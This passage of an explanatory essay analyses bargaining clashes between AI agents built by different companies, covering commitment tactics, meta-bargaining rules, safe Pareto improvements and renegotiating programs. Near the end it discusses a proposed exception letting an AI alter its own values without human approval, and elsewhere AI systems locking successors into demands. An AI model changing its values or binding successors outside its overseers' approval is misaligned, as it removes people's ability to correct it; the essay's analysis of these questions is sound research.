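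The soft type makes it less worthwhile to pretend to be tough, because an opponent facing an apparently tough player keeps waiting in the hope that the player is soft. By the time the opponent gives up, after about 2.3/*r* rounds, a payoff of 1 is worth only 0.1 to the player who held out. A flexible player may therefore prefer to accept a bad deal at the start.

The argument is most useful to designers when contracts are binding, both sides are about equally patient, and each can recognise what kind of stubborn agent the other might be. Two companies that have never met may not know enough about each other's agents to do this. Even then, the Nash target has an advantage over the egalitarian one, because a rival can't displace it just by being equally stubborn.

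### Commitments that collide

In a war of attrition, a flexible agent can always give in later. A company may try to win by removing its own agent's option to do so. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling explained why this can work. If Column's company makes its agent unable to accept anything except the Nash target, and Row's company knows this, Row does best to accept 1.75.

The tactic fails if both companies use it at the same time. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled players who try to commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Both may try this and then find that they would lose too much by backing down. Bargaining can therefore fail even though both sides know that an agreement would benefit them.

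Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a more pessimistic result. In their model, attempting to commit slightly lowers a player's payoff and succeeds with probability *q*, which is less than 1. After they rule out strategies that a rational player would never use, the only remaining outcome is that both players attempt to commit. Both attempts succeed, and the players end in conflict, with probability *q*<sup>2</sup>, or 81% of the time if *q* is 0.9.

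This happens because a player in their model can commit to taking almost everything. If Column might lock its agent into demanding (0.1, 6.8), Row risks only 0.1 by attempting its own commitment, and it gains a great deal if Column's attempt fails. Players have more to lose by resisting the egalitarian and Nash targets. Row would lose 1.75 by resisting a successful commitment to the Nash target, and Column would lose 2.11 by resisting one to the egalitarian target. A company that wants the other side to give in therefore has a reason to make a moderate demand.

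### When a longer future makes agreement harder

Patient players usually find it easier to cooperate, because future punishments matter more to them. Fearon argues that patience can also make them bargain harder over which agreement to adopt. In his model, two states first bargain over two possible deals in a war of attrition, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which trigger strategies enforce the deal they chose.

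In the second phase, a deal is easier to enforce when the states value the future more, detect cheating sooner, gain less from cheating, or lose more when cooperation ends. If the states are equally powerful, an equal deal is easier to enforce than an unequal one, because the state that gets less has more reason to cheat. If neither deal can be enforced, the states have no reason to bargain seriously.

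If both deals are enforceable, the winner of the first phase gets its preferred deal for a long time. A lower discount rate makes winning more valuable and reduces the loss from waiting. In the equilibria where the states don't settle at once, the average delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In the running example, it rises from about 4 rounds with a discount factor of 0.96 to about 16 with 0.99 and 157 with 0.999.

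Despite the longer delay, the players lose about 14% of the total value in all three cases, because patient players care less about each lost round. The extra rounds of conflict would matter more to outsiders who depend on the relationship, such as customers of the two companies.

Fearon finds a similar effect when the gains from cooperation last only a fixed time, since states have less reason to hold out for a deal that will soon expire. Suppose Row and Column don't discount the future but can cooperate for only *T* rounds, and ignore the problem of cheating in a known last round. The average delay is then about 0.14*T*, or 14 rounds if *T* is 100 and 136 if *T* is 1,000. Replacing one long agreement with ten short ones wouldn't shorten the total delay if the agents had to fight over each one. It would help only if the first settlement became a precedent for the rest.

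Trade talks provide some evidence for Fearon's account. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s made the key concessions only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon argues that the states bargained this hard because they expected the agreement to bind them for a long time.

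He also warns against concluding from these cases that bargaining is a greater obstacle than enforcement. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable may never start serious talks, so studies of negotiations tend to miss them.

The model also allows only two deals. Fearon justifies this by arguing that new proposals are hard to produce, for example when a government must first win over several domestic groups. In standard bargaining models, states that could offer any compromise and knew each other's payoffs would usually agree immediately. If they are uncertain about each other, long delays can occur even when many compromises are available, because a state can show that it needs a better offer by holding out.

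## Rules for settling between two bargaining solutions

The two companies could agree on a rule that takes both principles and returns a single outcome, instead of each waiting for the other to give in. Economists call this meta-bargaining. In *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995) consider two people, each with their own notion of a just outcome, and look for a procedure that leads to a compromise. Such a procedure needs only the payoffs and the two principles, so agents can run it before the first round without losing anything.

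### Tossing a coin between two solutions

The simplest procedure is to choose between the players' favourite solutions with a coin toss that both sides can see. The result can be inefficient, because the average of two points on a bent frontier can lie inside it. But Conley and Chakravorti (2004) show in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* that if the two candidates are the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the result is efficient in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

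The frontier of a Prisoner's Dilemma has at most two straight pieces, and any average of two points on the same piece is also on that piece. So we only need to check that the two solutions never lie on different pieces. In the running example, the pieces meet at mutual cooperation, (2, 3).

1. Mutual cooperation gives Row 84% of its aspiration (2 out of 2.375) and Column 43% (3 out of 7). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same percentage, so it must lie where Row gets less than 2 and Column more than 3. That is the upper piece.
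2. Along a straight line, the product of the gains is largest halfway between the points where the line meets the two axes. The line through the lower piece meets the horizontal axis at Row's aspiration, so the product peaks where Row gets half its aspiration, about 1.19. Row gets at least 2 everywhere on the lower piece, so the product only falls as we move down it from mutual cooperation. The Nash solution therefore can't lie below the corner.

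The argument works in any Prisoner's Dilemma with a corner at mutual cooperation. At that corner, the two players' percentages of their aspirations add up to at least 100, because the corner can't lie below the straight line joining the two aspirations. The player with the larger percentage therefore gets at least half its aspiration, which is all that step 2 requires. If the frontier has no corner, there is only one piece and nothing to prove. Other stage games can have frontiers with more corners, and in those games the two solutions can lie on different pieces.

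In the running example, choosing between these two solutions with a fair coin gives average payoffs of (1.58, 3.84), which is efficient. A fair coin between the egalitarian and Nash solutions is worse for both players than plain mutual cooperation. The egalitarian solution lies on the lower piece of the frontier and the Nash solution on the upper one, so every mixture of the two falls inside the corner. Mutual cooperation is better for both players than a coin that picks the egalitarian solution with a probability between 36% and 69%, and at other odds some other schedule is better for both.

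Flipping a coin also rewards exaggeration. Each player's expected payoff is the average of what the two named solutions give it, so each does best to name the solution that gives it the most, whatever the other names. If the companies could name any outcome, Row's company would name one close to (2.375, 0) and Column's company would name one close to (0, 7). The coin flip would then give them an expected payoff of about (1.19, 3.5). The Nash target would give Column the same payoff but would give Row 1.75.

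### Cutting down incompatible claims

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Van Damme (1986) proposed a better procedure, which works in stages and gives players less to gain from an extreme claim.

1. Each player names a bargaining solution and claims the payoff that this solution gives it.
2. The procedure removes every outcome that would give either player more than its claim.
3. Each player applies its solution to the outcomes that remain, which may change its claim. The procedure then makes another cut, and so on.

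Suppose Row names the Nash solution and Column names Kalai-Smorodinsky. Row claims 1.75 and Column claims 4.17. These claims are incompatible, because a payoff of 4.17 for Column leaves only 1.41 for Row. The first cut lowers the maximum Row can hope for from 2.375 to 1.75, and Column's from 7 to 4.17. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives each player about 91% of their new maximum, which reduces Column's claim to 3.81.

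| Stage | Row's claim (Nash) | Column's claim (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | What Column's claim leaves for Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 4.17 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.81 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.65 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.57 | 1.71 |
| Limit | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

The gap between Column's claim and 3.5 roughly halves at each stage, and the two claims become compatible in the limit, at the Nash target.

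Row's claim stays the same because the Nash solution satisfies contraction independence, which economists usually call independence of irrelevant alternatives. None of the cuts removes (1.75, 3.5), so that point remains the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't satisfy contraction independence, so Column's claim shrinks as each cut lowers its aspiration.

Van Damme treats the procedure as a game in which each player chooses which solution to name. If both companies named Kalai-Smorodinsky, Row would get 1.41, but it could get 1.75 by naming the Nash solution instead. If Row names the Nash solution, Column cannot gain by naming a different one, because the procedure reduces any larger claim to 3.5 and a smaller claim would give Column less. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining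 game. Other solutions can be equilibrium choices in particular games, such as symmetric ones, where the solutions agree.

A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can reasonably object to the second step. Column's original claim rested on the fact that it could have earned 7, and the procedure replaces that fact with Column's previous claim. Somebody who thinks that lost opportunities matter to fairness has no reason to accept the replacement, because it assumes that they don't matter and then favours the one solution that doesn't depend on them.

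According to a review of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme proves that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace contraction independence in the case for the Nash solution. But other ways of weakening contraction independence allow other solutions. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) restricts the axiom so that the chosen outcome can change when bargaining power shifts. The solutions that satisfy this version still score outcomes by a product of the players' payoffs, each divided by the most that player could get, but with different weights for the players, recalculated for each outcome. A designer who rejects full contraction independence therefore doesn't have to adopt Kalai-Smorodinsky.

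### Which solutions may take part

Van Damme requires any solution the players name to be efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive. Risk sensitivity means that a player never loses when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian solution, so the procedure in this form doesn't apply to the original clash between Row and Column.

Admitting the egalitarian solution without changing anything else wouldn't resolve the conflict. Row would claim 2.11 and Column 3.5. The cut would remove every outcome that gives Row more than 2.11 or Column more than 3.5, but both players' target outcomes would remain available. Because the egalitarian solution, like the Nash solution, satisfies contraction independence, neither claim would change at any later stage, and the two would stay incompatible forever. This deadlock can't arise among the solutions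 that van Damme admits, because by Nash's theorem the Nash solution is the only one of them that satisfies contraction independence.

Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the restriction. Any number of players can take part, each may name any bargaining solution, and the result is still the Nash solution. Row's company could therefore enter an agent that favours equal gains, but it should expect to receive 1.75.

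Van Damme's procedure can also be inefficient when both players claim too little. Suppose Row names Kalai-Smorodinsky and Column names the Nash solution, each choosing the solution that favours the other. Row claims 1.41 and Column 3.5. After the cut, the best remaining outcome for both is (1.41, 3.5), and every efficient solution selects it, although Column could have had 4.17 without Row getting any less. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the mechanism isn't Pareto optimal and proposes a modified one that is better behaved and leads to the same conclusions.

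The Nash solution can also emerge when neither side proposes it. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) show that their Unanimous-Concession procedure produces the Nash solution when the two sides hold dual egalitarian criteria. In the related problem of dividing a bankrupt estate, the dual of sharing the awards equally is sharing the losses equally. Their result supports the Nash solution as a compromise between two ideas of equality, whereas van Damme's supports it as the choice a player would make to protect its own payoff.

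Designers who want equality could instead look for a scale that doesn't depend on payoff units. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) uses the example of two Roman consuls who have to choose a common policy. If they fail to agree, a random default decides. For any policy, each consul can work out the probability that the default would leave them worse off, and these probabilities provide a common scale. Doubling all of Column's payoffs wouldn't change its probabilities, so the egalitarian principle could use them without the usual objection. But Row's and Column's companies would first have to agree on the random default, and each would want one that made its own preferred outcomes score low on this scale.

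### Raising the disagreement point

Other procedures raise the disagreement point, the payoffs players receive if they fail to agree, instead of removing outcomes in which a player claims too much. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes a Minimal Agreement Procedure for players who favour different solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, which converges to a point on the Pareto frontier.

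One natural rule starts by guaranteeing each player the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for it, since both sides already accept that it should get at least that much. For Row and Column, the egalitarian and Nash proposals guarantee (1.75, 2.11). These are also the most the players could earn in equilibrium if each enforced its own target against the other. Each player then reapplies its own solution, with the guaranteed payoffs as the new disagreement point.

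| Stage | Egalitarian proposal | Nash proposal | New disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.11, 2.11) | (1.75, 3.5) | (1.75, 2.11) |
| 2 | (2.07, 2.43) | (2, 3) | (2, 2.43) |
| 3 | (2.06, 2.50) | (2.04, 2.72) | (2.04, 2.50) |
| Limit | (2.06, 2.54) | (2.06, 2.54) | (2.06, 2.54) |

Both solutions respond to a change in the disagreement point, so contraction independence doesn't cause a deadlock here. The limit is efficient, and each player does better than under the target they like less.

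Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, also justifies a mechanism with a step-by-step bargaining procedure. If each step makes the average of the two solutions the new disagreement point, Row and Column start from (1.93, 2.81), the payoffs from a fair coin toss. The egalitarian solution is now about (2.01, 2.89) and the Nash solution is (2, 3). Both lie on the lower piece of the frontier, so their average, (2.01, 2.94), is efficient and the process stops. The players can achieve it with 71 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which only Row defects. This avoids the inefficiency of the coin toss through almost constant mutual cooperation, which neither solution originally recommended.

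But these procedures can again reward a player for misrepresenting its principle. Suppose Row's company says it favours equal gains but counts Column's points double, which changes its opening proposal to (2.24, 1.12). If the procedure guarantees each player the smaller of its proposed payoffs, the limit moves from (2.06, 2.54) to about (2.18, 1.52). Row gains 0.13 per round and Column loses about 1. Column's company would find it hard to prove that Row's company chose the units to gain this advantage. Van Damme's insistence on scale invariance has the practical advantage that players can't gain by choosing their units, but it also excludes designers who sincerely believe in equal gains.

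All of these calculations assume that both agents know both players' payoffs. Without that knowledge, even a neutral third party may be unable to pick out a single fair outcome. Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, studies cake-sharing procedures whose equilibria should lead to the right outcome whatever the players' preferences are. The narrowest efficient and symmetric solution that such a procedure can implement is the set of all efficient outcomes that give each player at least half of the most that player could get.

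In the running example, the midpoint is (1.19, 3.5), and the efficient outcomes that meet this standard run from (1.19, 4.63) to (1.75, 3.5). They include the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky targets but not the egalitarian one. The result is about dividing a cake, so it may not carry over exactly to Row and Column's game, but it suggests that a third party who didn't know their payoffs would still leave them many outcomes to disagree over.

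### Disagreement about the procedure

The main objection to all these procedures is that both agents must use the same one. If Row's agent takes the smaller payoffs at each stage and Column's takes the averages, Row's will plan for (2.06, 2.54) and Column's for (2.01, 2.94). Row's agent defects alone in about 12% of rounds under its own schedule, but in only one round out of 72 under Column's. Agents that check every move and punish deviations forever would end up in permanent defection, as they did when they disagreed about the target.

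The companies also have reasons to prefer different procedures. If Row favours the Nash solution and Column favours Kalai-Smorodinsky, van Damme's procedure gives them (1.75, 3.5). Raising the disagreement point gives them (1.58, 3.84), whether each stage uses the smaller payoffs or the averages. Row's company would therefore argue for van Damme's procedure, and Column's would argue for raising the disagreement point.

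Worse, economists have found a procedure or a ranking to support each of the main principles. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a mechanism that Chun proposed as an alternative to van Damme's. With one modification, the egalitarian solution becomes the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every game. Trockel's *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* constructs games whose only equilibrium supports a chosen solution. The method works for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, among others.

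*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) compares bargaining solutions instead of individual outcomes. It rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. The solution with the largest total ranks first in any ranking of solutions that satisfies certain axioms of fairness and consistency.

| Procedure or ranking | Solution it supports | Payoffs in the example |
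|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's cuts, and Trockel's universal version | Nash | (1.75, 3.5) |
| The modification of Chun's mechanism | Egalitarian | (2.11, 2.11) |
| Trockel's games with a single equilibrium | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1.41, 4.17) |
| Pivato's ranking of solutions | Largest sum after rescaling | (2, 3) |

A company that knows this literature can therefore recommend whichever procedure leads to the outcome it wants. Once a player has accepted the rules of the game, it can use an equilibrium result such as van Damme's to decide which solution to name, but the result doesn't give a player that expects to lose under those rules any reason to accept them.

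Moving the disagreement from the targets to the procedure for settling between them can still make it smaller. Under the original targets, 0.36 per round was at stake for Row and 1.39 for Column. If the companies disagree only about whether to use the smaller payoffs or the averages, the stakes fall to about 0.05 for Row and 0.41 for Column. Both procedures also give each player more than it would get under the target it likes less, so a company does better by conceding on the procedure than by conceding on the target.

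Smaller stakes should also shorten a war of attrition. By the same formulas as before, the average delay falls by a factor of about seven, from 157 rounds to 22 at a discount factor of 0.999. The expected payoffs rise from (1.75, 2.11) to about (2.01, 2.54).

Two companies may also find it easier to agree on a procedure because neither has to admit that the other's principle is right. Row's company can keep believing in equal gains and still accept a rule that gives the Nash solution some weight. And if they choose the procedure before they know which of them will be in the stronger position in a particular game, neither can tailor it to its own advantage. A company that expected to play Row and Column equally often would average about 2.48 per round under the averaging procedure and 2.30 if each stage used the smaller payoffs, so both companies would choose averaging.

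These gains depend on the companies considering only procedures that give some weight to both principles. If Column's company insists on Trockel's universal version because it leads to the Nash solution, and Row's insists on the modified Chun mechanism because it leads to the egalitarian one, they gain nothing by arguing about procedures, because the stakes are again 0.36 and 1.39.

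## What designers can arrange before deployment

Both agents in the clash do what their companies built them to do. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) similarly models personal assistants and self-driving vehicles as machines that act for the people who delegate to them and have to deal with each other. The companies can prevent a clash more easily than their agents can, because before deployment neither agent has started to punish the other and either company can still change its agent's design.

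### Agreeing on more than a principle

The companies have to agree on the schedule, the test for deviations and the punishment as well as the welfare function. Many pairs of agents achieve the Nash bargaining solution, so even if both companies accept it, they may choose agents from different pairs, which can clash over the order of the rounds or the length of a punishment.

Two companies' agents may also hold different beliefs about facts that only one side knows. Game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that players assign the same probabilities to such facts before they learn anything. Nothing ensures this when the companies train their agents separately.

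Suppose some companies can lock an agent into a target permanently, while others can only pretend to. Column's company announces that its agent is locked into the Nash target. If Row's agent gives way, Row gets 1.75 per round. If it insists on the egalitarian target, Row gets 2.11 if the announcement was a bluff and 0 if it was true. Row's agent should insist only if it puts the chance of a real lock below about 17%.

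Now suppose Column's company really can lock its agent. The company does so because it thinks that Row's agent puts the chance at 30% and will give way. But Row's agent puts the chance at 10% and insists, so both get nothing. They clash only because the two sides work from different estimates. If both had used 30%, Row's agent would have given way, and if both had used 10%, Column's company would have foreseen the refusal and left its agent unlocked.

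The companies could agree in advance on how their agents will form such estimates. They could choose a body of evidence that both agents can see and a measure of how well an estimate fits it, and both agents would then adopt the estimate that fits best. Averaging the agents' own reports wouldn't work, because Row's agent would gain by reporting a low figure and Column's by reporting a high one.

Companies that can coordinate this closely could instead build one agent together, which would have no counterpart to clash with. They may still prefer separate agents so that each company controls its own, or to avoid a single point of failure. They may also only have time to agree on what happens in the highest-stakes encounters.

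### Improving on a clash without predicting it

Companies may find it hard to reach an agreement if they expect different results without one. If each company expects to get its way, Row's expects 2.11 per round and Column's expects 3.5. No outcome in the game gives both of them that much, so no compromise would be acceptable to both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a type of agreement that avoids this obstacle. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as before, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the aim with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which option is better for them usually depends on how they would play Chicken, whereas no one has to predict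 how the players would act to know that a safe Pareto improvement is better.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, principals by default tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The principals then look for joint instructions that would be better for both of them. These instructions tell the representatives to consider only some of the available moves and to value the outcomes differently from their principals. The argument assumes that the representatives never make a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

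In the running example, both companies get 0 if they choose different targets. Suppose they arrange a fallback that gives each company 1 per round after a mismatch. The table shows what happens in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

| Arrangement | Chance of a mismatch | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 51% | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Fallback, and the agents take it into account | 54% | 1.45 | 1.77 |
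| Fallback, but the agents choose as if a mismatch still gave 0 | 51% | 1.47 | 1.83 |

When the agents take the fallback into account, insisting becomes less risky, so both insist more often. They still gain on average here, but that isn't guaranteed, because a pair that would have matched on the Nash target might now end up with the fallback instead. If the agents choose as if nothing had changed, mismatches turn out better and matches stay the same, so the fallback can't leave either agent worse off.

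A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two ways to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. In a simulated conflict, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. With a surrogate goal, an agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the original one. Anyone threatening the successor will then target the new goal, so carrying out the threat doesn't harm the original goal.

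Each company must be able to check that the other's agent bargains as instructed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this requires a close view of how the agent makes decisions, which is impossible to get when the decisions happen in people's heads. They prefer promises that others can verify afterwards by watching the game, so that courts or concern for reputation can enforce them.

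One method is a token game. The players first promise to carry out a particular mixture of real moves for each possible result, then write down moves that have no effect in themselves. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0 respectively. Two announcements give each country 2, and two navies give each −10. The token game turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays the same, 0 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 3.2. The paper lists −5.5 for two navies, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even mixture of two announcements and two navies. Every payoff improves or stays the same, and the countries have no reason to play differently, because rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change their preferences.

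Token games can't help Row and Column. Both targets are efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave them unchanged. For each player, the new payoffs must also lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Since each player's payoffs at the two targets are different and both stay fixed, all of that player's other payoffs must stay fixed too, and a mismatch still gives (0, 0).

### Adding payments

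In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also allow the players to pay each other. They assume that payments lose no value when transferred and that no player runs out of money. Under these assumptions, payments resolve the conflict in the running example.

The largest total payoff in the game is 7.5 per round, which the players reach when Row always cooperates and Column always defects. Row then gets −0.5 and Column gets 8, so Column has to compensate Row. Any payment between about 2.61 and 4.5 per round gives both players more than their own favourite targets would. Payments also remove the disagreement over principles, because the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then all give equal shares of 3.75, which requires a payment of 4.25.

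This works only if both companies value the payoffs in money, or in something they can exchange for money at a steady rate. Column's company must also keep paying, although Row's agent can stop cooperating if it doesn't. Two trading companies may meet these conditions, but two governments disputing territory may not.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme in which the players sell an investor a security that pays out when they bargain badly. Suppose Row and Column choose their targets in a token game but always follow the Nash schedule, which gives 5.25 in total. They then make payments that leave each player with what the token result would have given it, and the investor receives the rest. After a mismatch, the investor gets the full 5.25. An investor who expected the players to choose at random, as in the equilibrium above, would pay up to 2.98 per round for the security. If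 the companies split the 2.98 equally, their expected payoffs rise to about 2.4 for Row and 2.8 for Column. The companies need not agree on how likely a mismatch is, but the investor must have no influence over their agents.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, to see how often safe improvements exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method found an improvement in 6.4% of the games, plain token games in 9.0%, and token games with payments in 46.3%. The last figure includes games in which only one player could gain, which made up 33% of all games. The payoffs were random numbers, so these percentages don't measure how often real negotiations would allow an improvement.

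When several safe improvements exist, the players still have to choose one. In a single round of the running example, both players defect by default and get nothing, so every enforceable outcome is a safe improvement, and Row and Column still have their original dispute over which to choose. In the random games where payments allowed both players to gain but their favourite improvements differed, a player who accepted the other's favourite got on average only 9% of its largest possible gain, compared with 62% under a Nash bargain over the improvements.

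### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution to this problem of choice in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In a program game, each principal submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move.

Assistants that can read each other's code can still clash. In one example, two assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. Each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to a firm demand, so both submit programs that always demand their own favourite slot, and the meeting never takes place.

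A renegotiating program adds a second stage to whatever program the principal would otherwise have used, which is called its default:

1. It reads the other program and checks whether that program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it looks up a better outcome in a list that its principal has supplied.
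4. If both programs name the same better outcome, they play it. Otherwise they keep to the result of their defaults.

In the scheduling example, both programs could list slot 3 as the replacement for a failed meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding this stage, as long as the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. More precisely, a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with the player must treat it exactly as it would have treated the default.

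The principals could still supply lists that don't match. In an extended version, each program therefore specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

This version guarantees each player a floor equal to their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the efficient outcomes run from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the floor is (2, 1). Suppose the defaults clash and give (0, 0). Row's program adds to its set every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row at least 2. Column's program adds every outcome that gives Row exactly 2 and Column at least 1. The only outcome that both programs add is (2, 1).

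Row risks nothing by adding these outcomes, because none of them gives Column more than 1, so Column can't use them to get a better deal. Row can also still hope for (4, 1), which is one of them. If Row also offered outcomes better for Column, Column would have a reason to refuse (4, 1) and wait for those. The result therefore needs a second assumption about beliefs, namely that the other side won't respond to the addition by withdrawing anything it would otherwise have accepted.

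How much the floor is worth depends on how far the efficient outcomes extend:

| Game | Efficient outcomes | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | From (3, 1) to (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | From (4, 1) to (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Running example, all outcomes above the threat point | From (0, 7) to (2.375, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Running example, only outcomes between the two targets | From (1.75, 3.5) to (2.11, 2.11) | (1.75, 2.11) |

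In Bach or Stravinsky, the floor is well above both the threat point of (1.33, 0.67) and the zero payoffs that mismatched agents earned in the 2021 experiments. In the running example, the frontier extends down to the threat payoffs, so the floor guarantees Row and Column only what they already get from mutual defection.

The companies can raise each player's guaranteed minimum payoff by first ruling out every outcome that gives either player more than its own target. Neither company gives up anything it was aiming for, and each is guaranteed at least what it would get by accepting the other's target. But the rule also rewards large claims, because if Column's company first raised its target to (0.84, 5.33), Row's guaranteed minimum would fall from 1.75 to 0.84.

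DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher floor is possible in general. Even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds that must each improve both payoffs, they may finish barely above the floor. This can happen when each side expects the other to accept almost anything in the last round. Each then concedes as little as possible in every earlier round, and in Bach or Stravinsky they might finish at (2.01, 1.01).

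### What renegotiation takes for granted

These results assume that programs can read each other's code exactly, that the principals submit them at the same time, and that everyone knows all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that looser forms of conditional commitment could play a similar role. A country could pass a climate bill that binds it only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, could make a transaction conditional on what other contracts specify.

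The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper, lists several problems it still wants to solve. It thinks the set-based program needs revision because the program offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. In unpublished work, it has found that the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely.

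Another problem is that a company may demand more if it expects renegotiation to soften any clash, much as insured people may take more risks. The other company will then refuse to take part in renegotiation. The agenda proposes two tests for whether an agent's demands are free of this effect. Under participation independence, the agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of the gains from everyone because it expects most counterparts to renegotiate, but would have demanded 50% from a counterpart it knew wouldn't renegotiate. This agent passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers at the center haven't settled whether an agent needs to pass both.

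### Measures that need less transparency

Companies can take simpler precautions that don't require anyone to read an agent's code, such as publishing the agent's target. Like the commitments Schelling described, this can prevent a clash but favours whoever acts first.

Such commitments can also conflict, especially if they take time to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either learns what the other has done. Companies that publish targets should therefore treat them as provisional for a fixed period, so that they have time to notice a mismatch.

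An agent could also declare its whole schedule when it meets another agent, so that both learn of a mismatch before the first round. A cheat could declare the egalitarian schedule too, but keeping its promise would limit it to two defections in nine rounds, which still gives Column 2.11. Outsiders could check whether it broke that promise by defecting more often. The agents also need a rule for responding to a declaration, such as a shared default.

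A default specifies what agents do when their declared targets differ. In the running example, the default could be cooperation in every round, which leaves no order of play to disagree about. Each company would then do best by insisting on its own target, whatever the other did. If the other company insisted, Row would get 2 by insisting too, instead of 1.75 by giving way, and Column would get 3 instead of 2.11. Both would therefore insist and always end up with (2, 3). The default in effect replaces both targets, so the companies have to accept it as a settlement. That may be harder in games where no outcome stands out as clearly as mutual cooperation does here.

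Companies can also test their agents against each other before release. Ten rounds are enough to reveal the clash between the egalitarian and Nash schedules, but only if the test covers both roles, because agents that tolerate harmless deviations cooperate throughout when their principles are swapped. Ten companies would need 90 matches per game to test every pair in both roles. They would need fewer matches if they maintained a shared set of reference agents, one for each common principle. With four of these, each company would need only eight matches per game, however many other companies there were.

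If companies test their actual agents against each other, one company can exploit what it learns about the other's agent. For example, a company that learns that the other agent gives way after ten rounds of conflict can build its own to hold out for eleven. Testing against reference agents avoids this problem. Tests between actual agents also cover only the versions that took part, so the companies would have to repeat them whenever one of them retrained its agent.

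### How serious the problem is for AI

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously lead to agreement. An AI system could become powerful without being good at avoiding bargaining failures, because most of the tasks that make it powerful don't require this skill. Even perfectly rational agents can start from different beliefs or principles, since no theory of rationality selects a single equilibrium. The two scheduling programs, for example, fail to agree although each can read the other's code and makes the best choice given its principal's beliefs.

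*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three ways multi-agent systems can fail, and includes commitment and trust problems among seven factors that raise the risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that early decisions could prevent later systems from using some remedies. For example, a developer might prohibit its AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against the AI developing its own goals, but it also prevents the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict has cut it off from everyone who could approve the change. The center suggests a narrow exception for such cases. A developer would have to weigh that against the risk that the AI misjudges when the exception applies.

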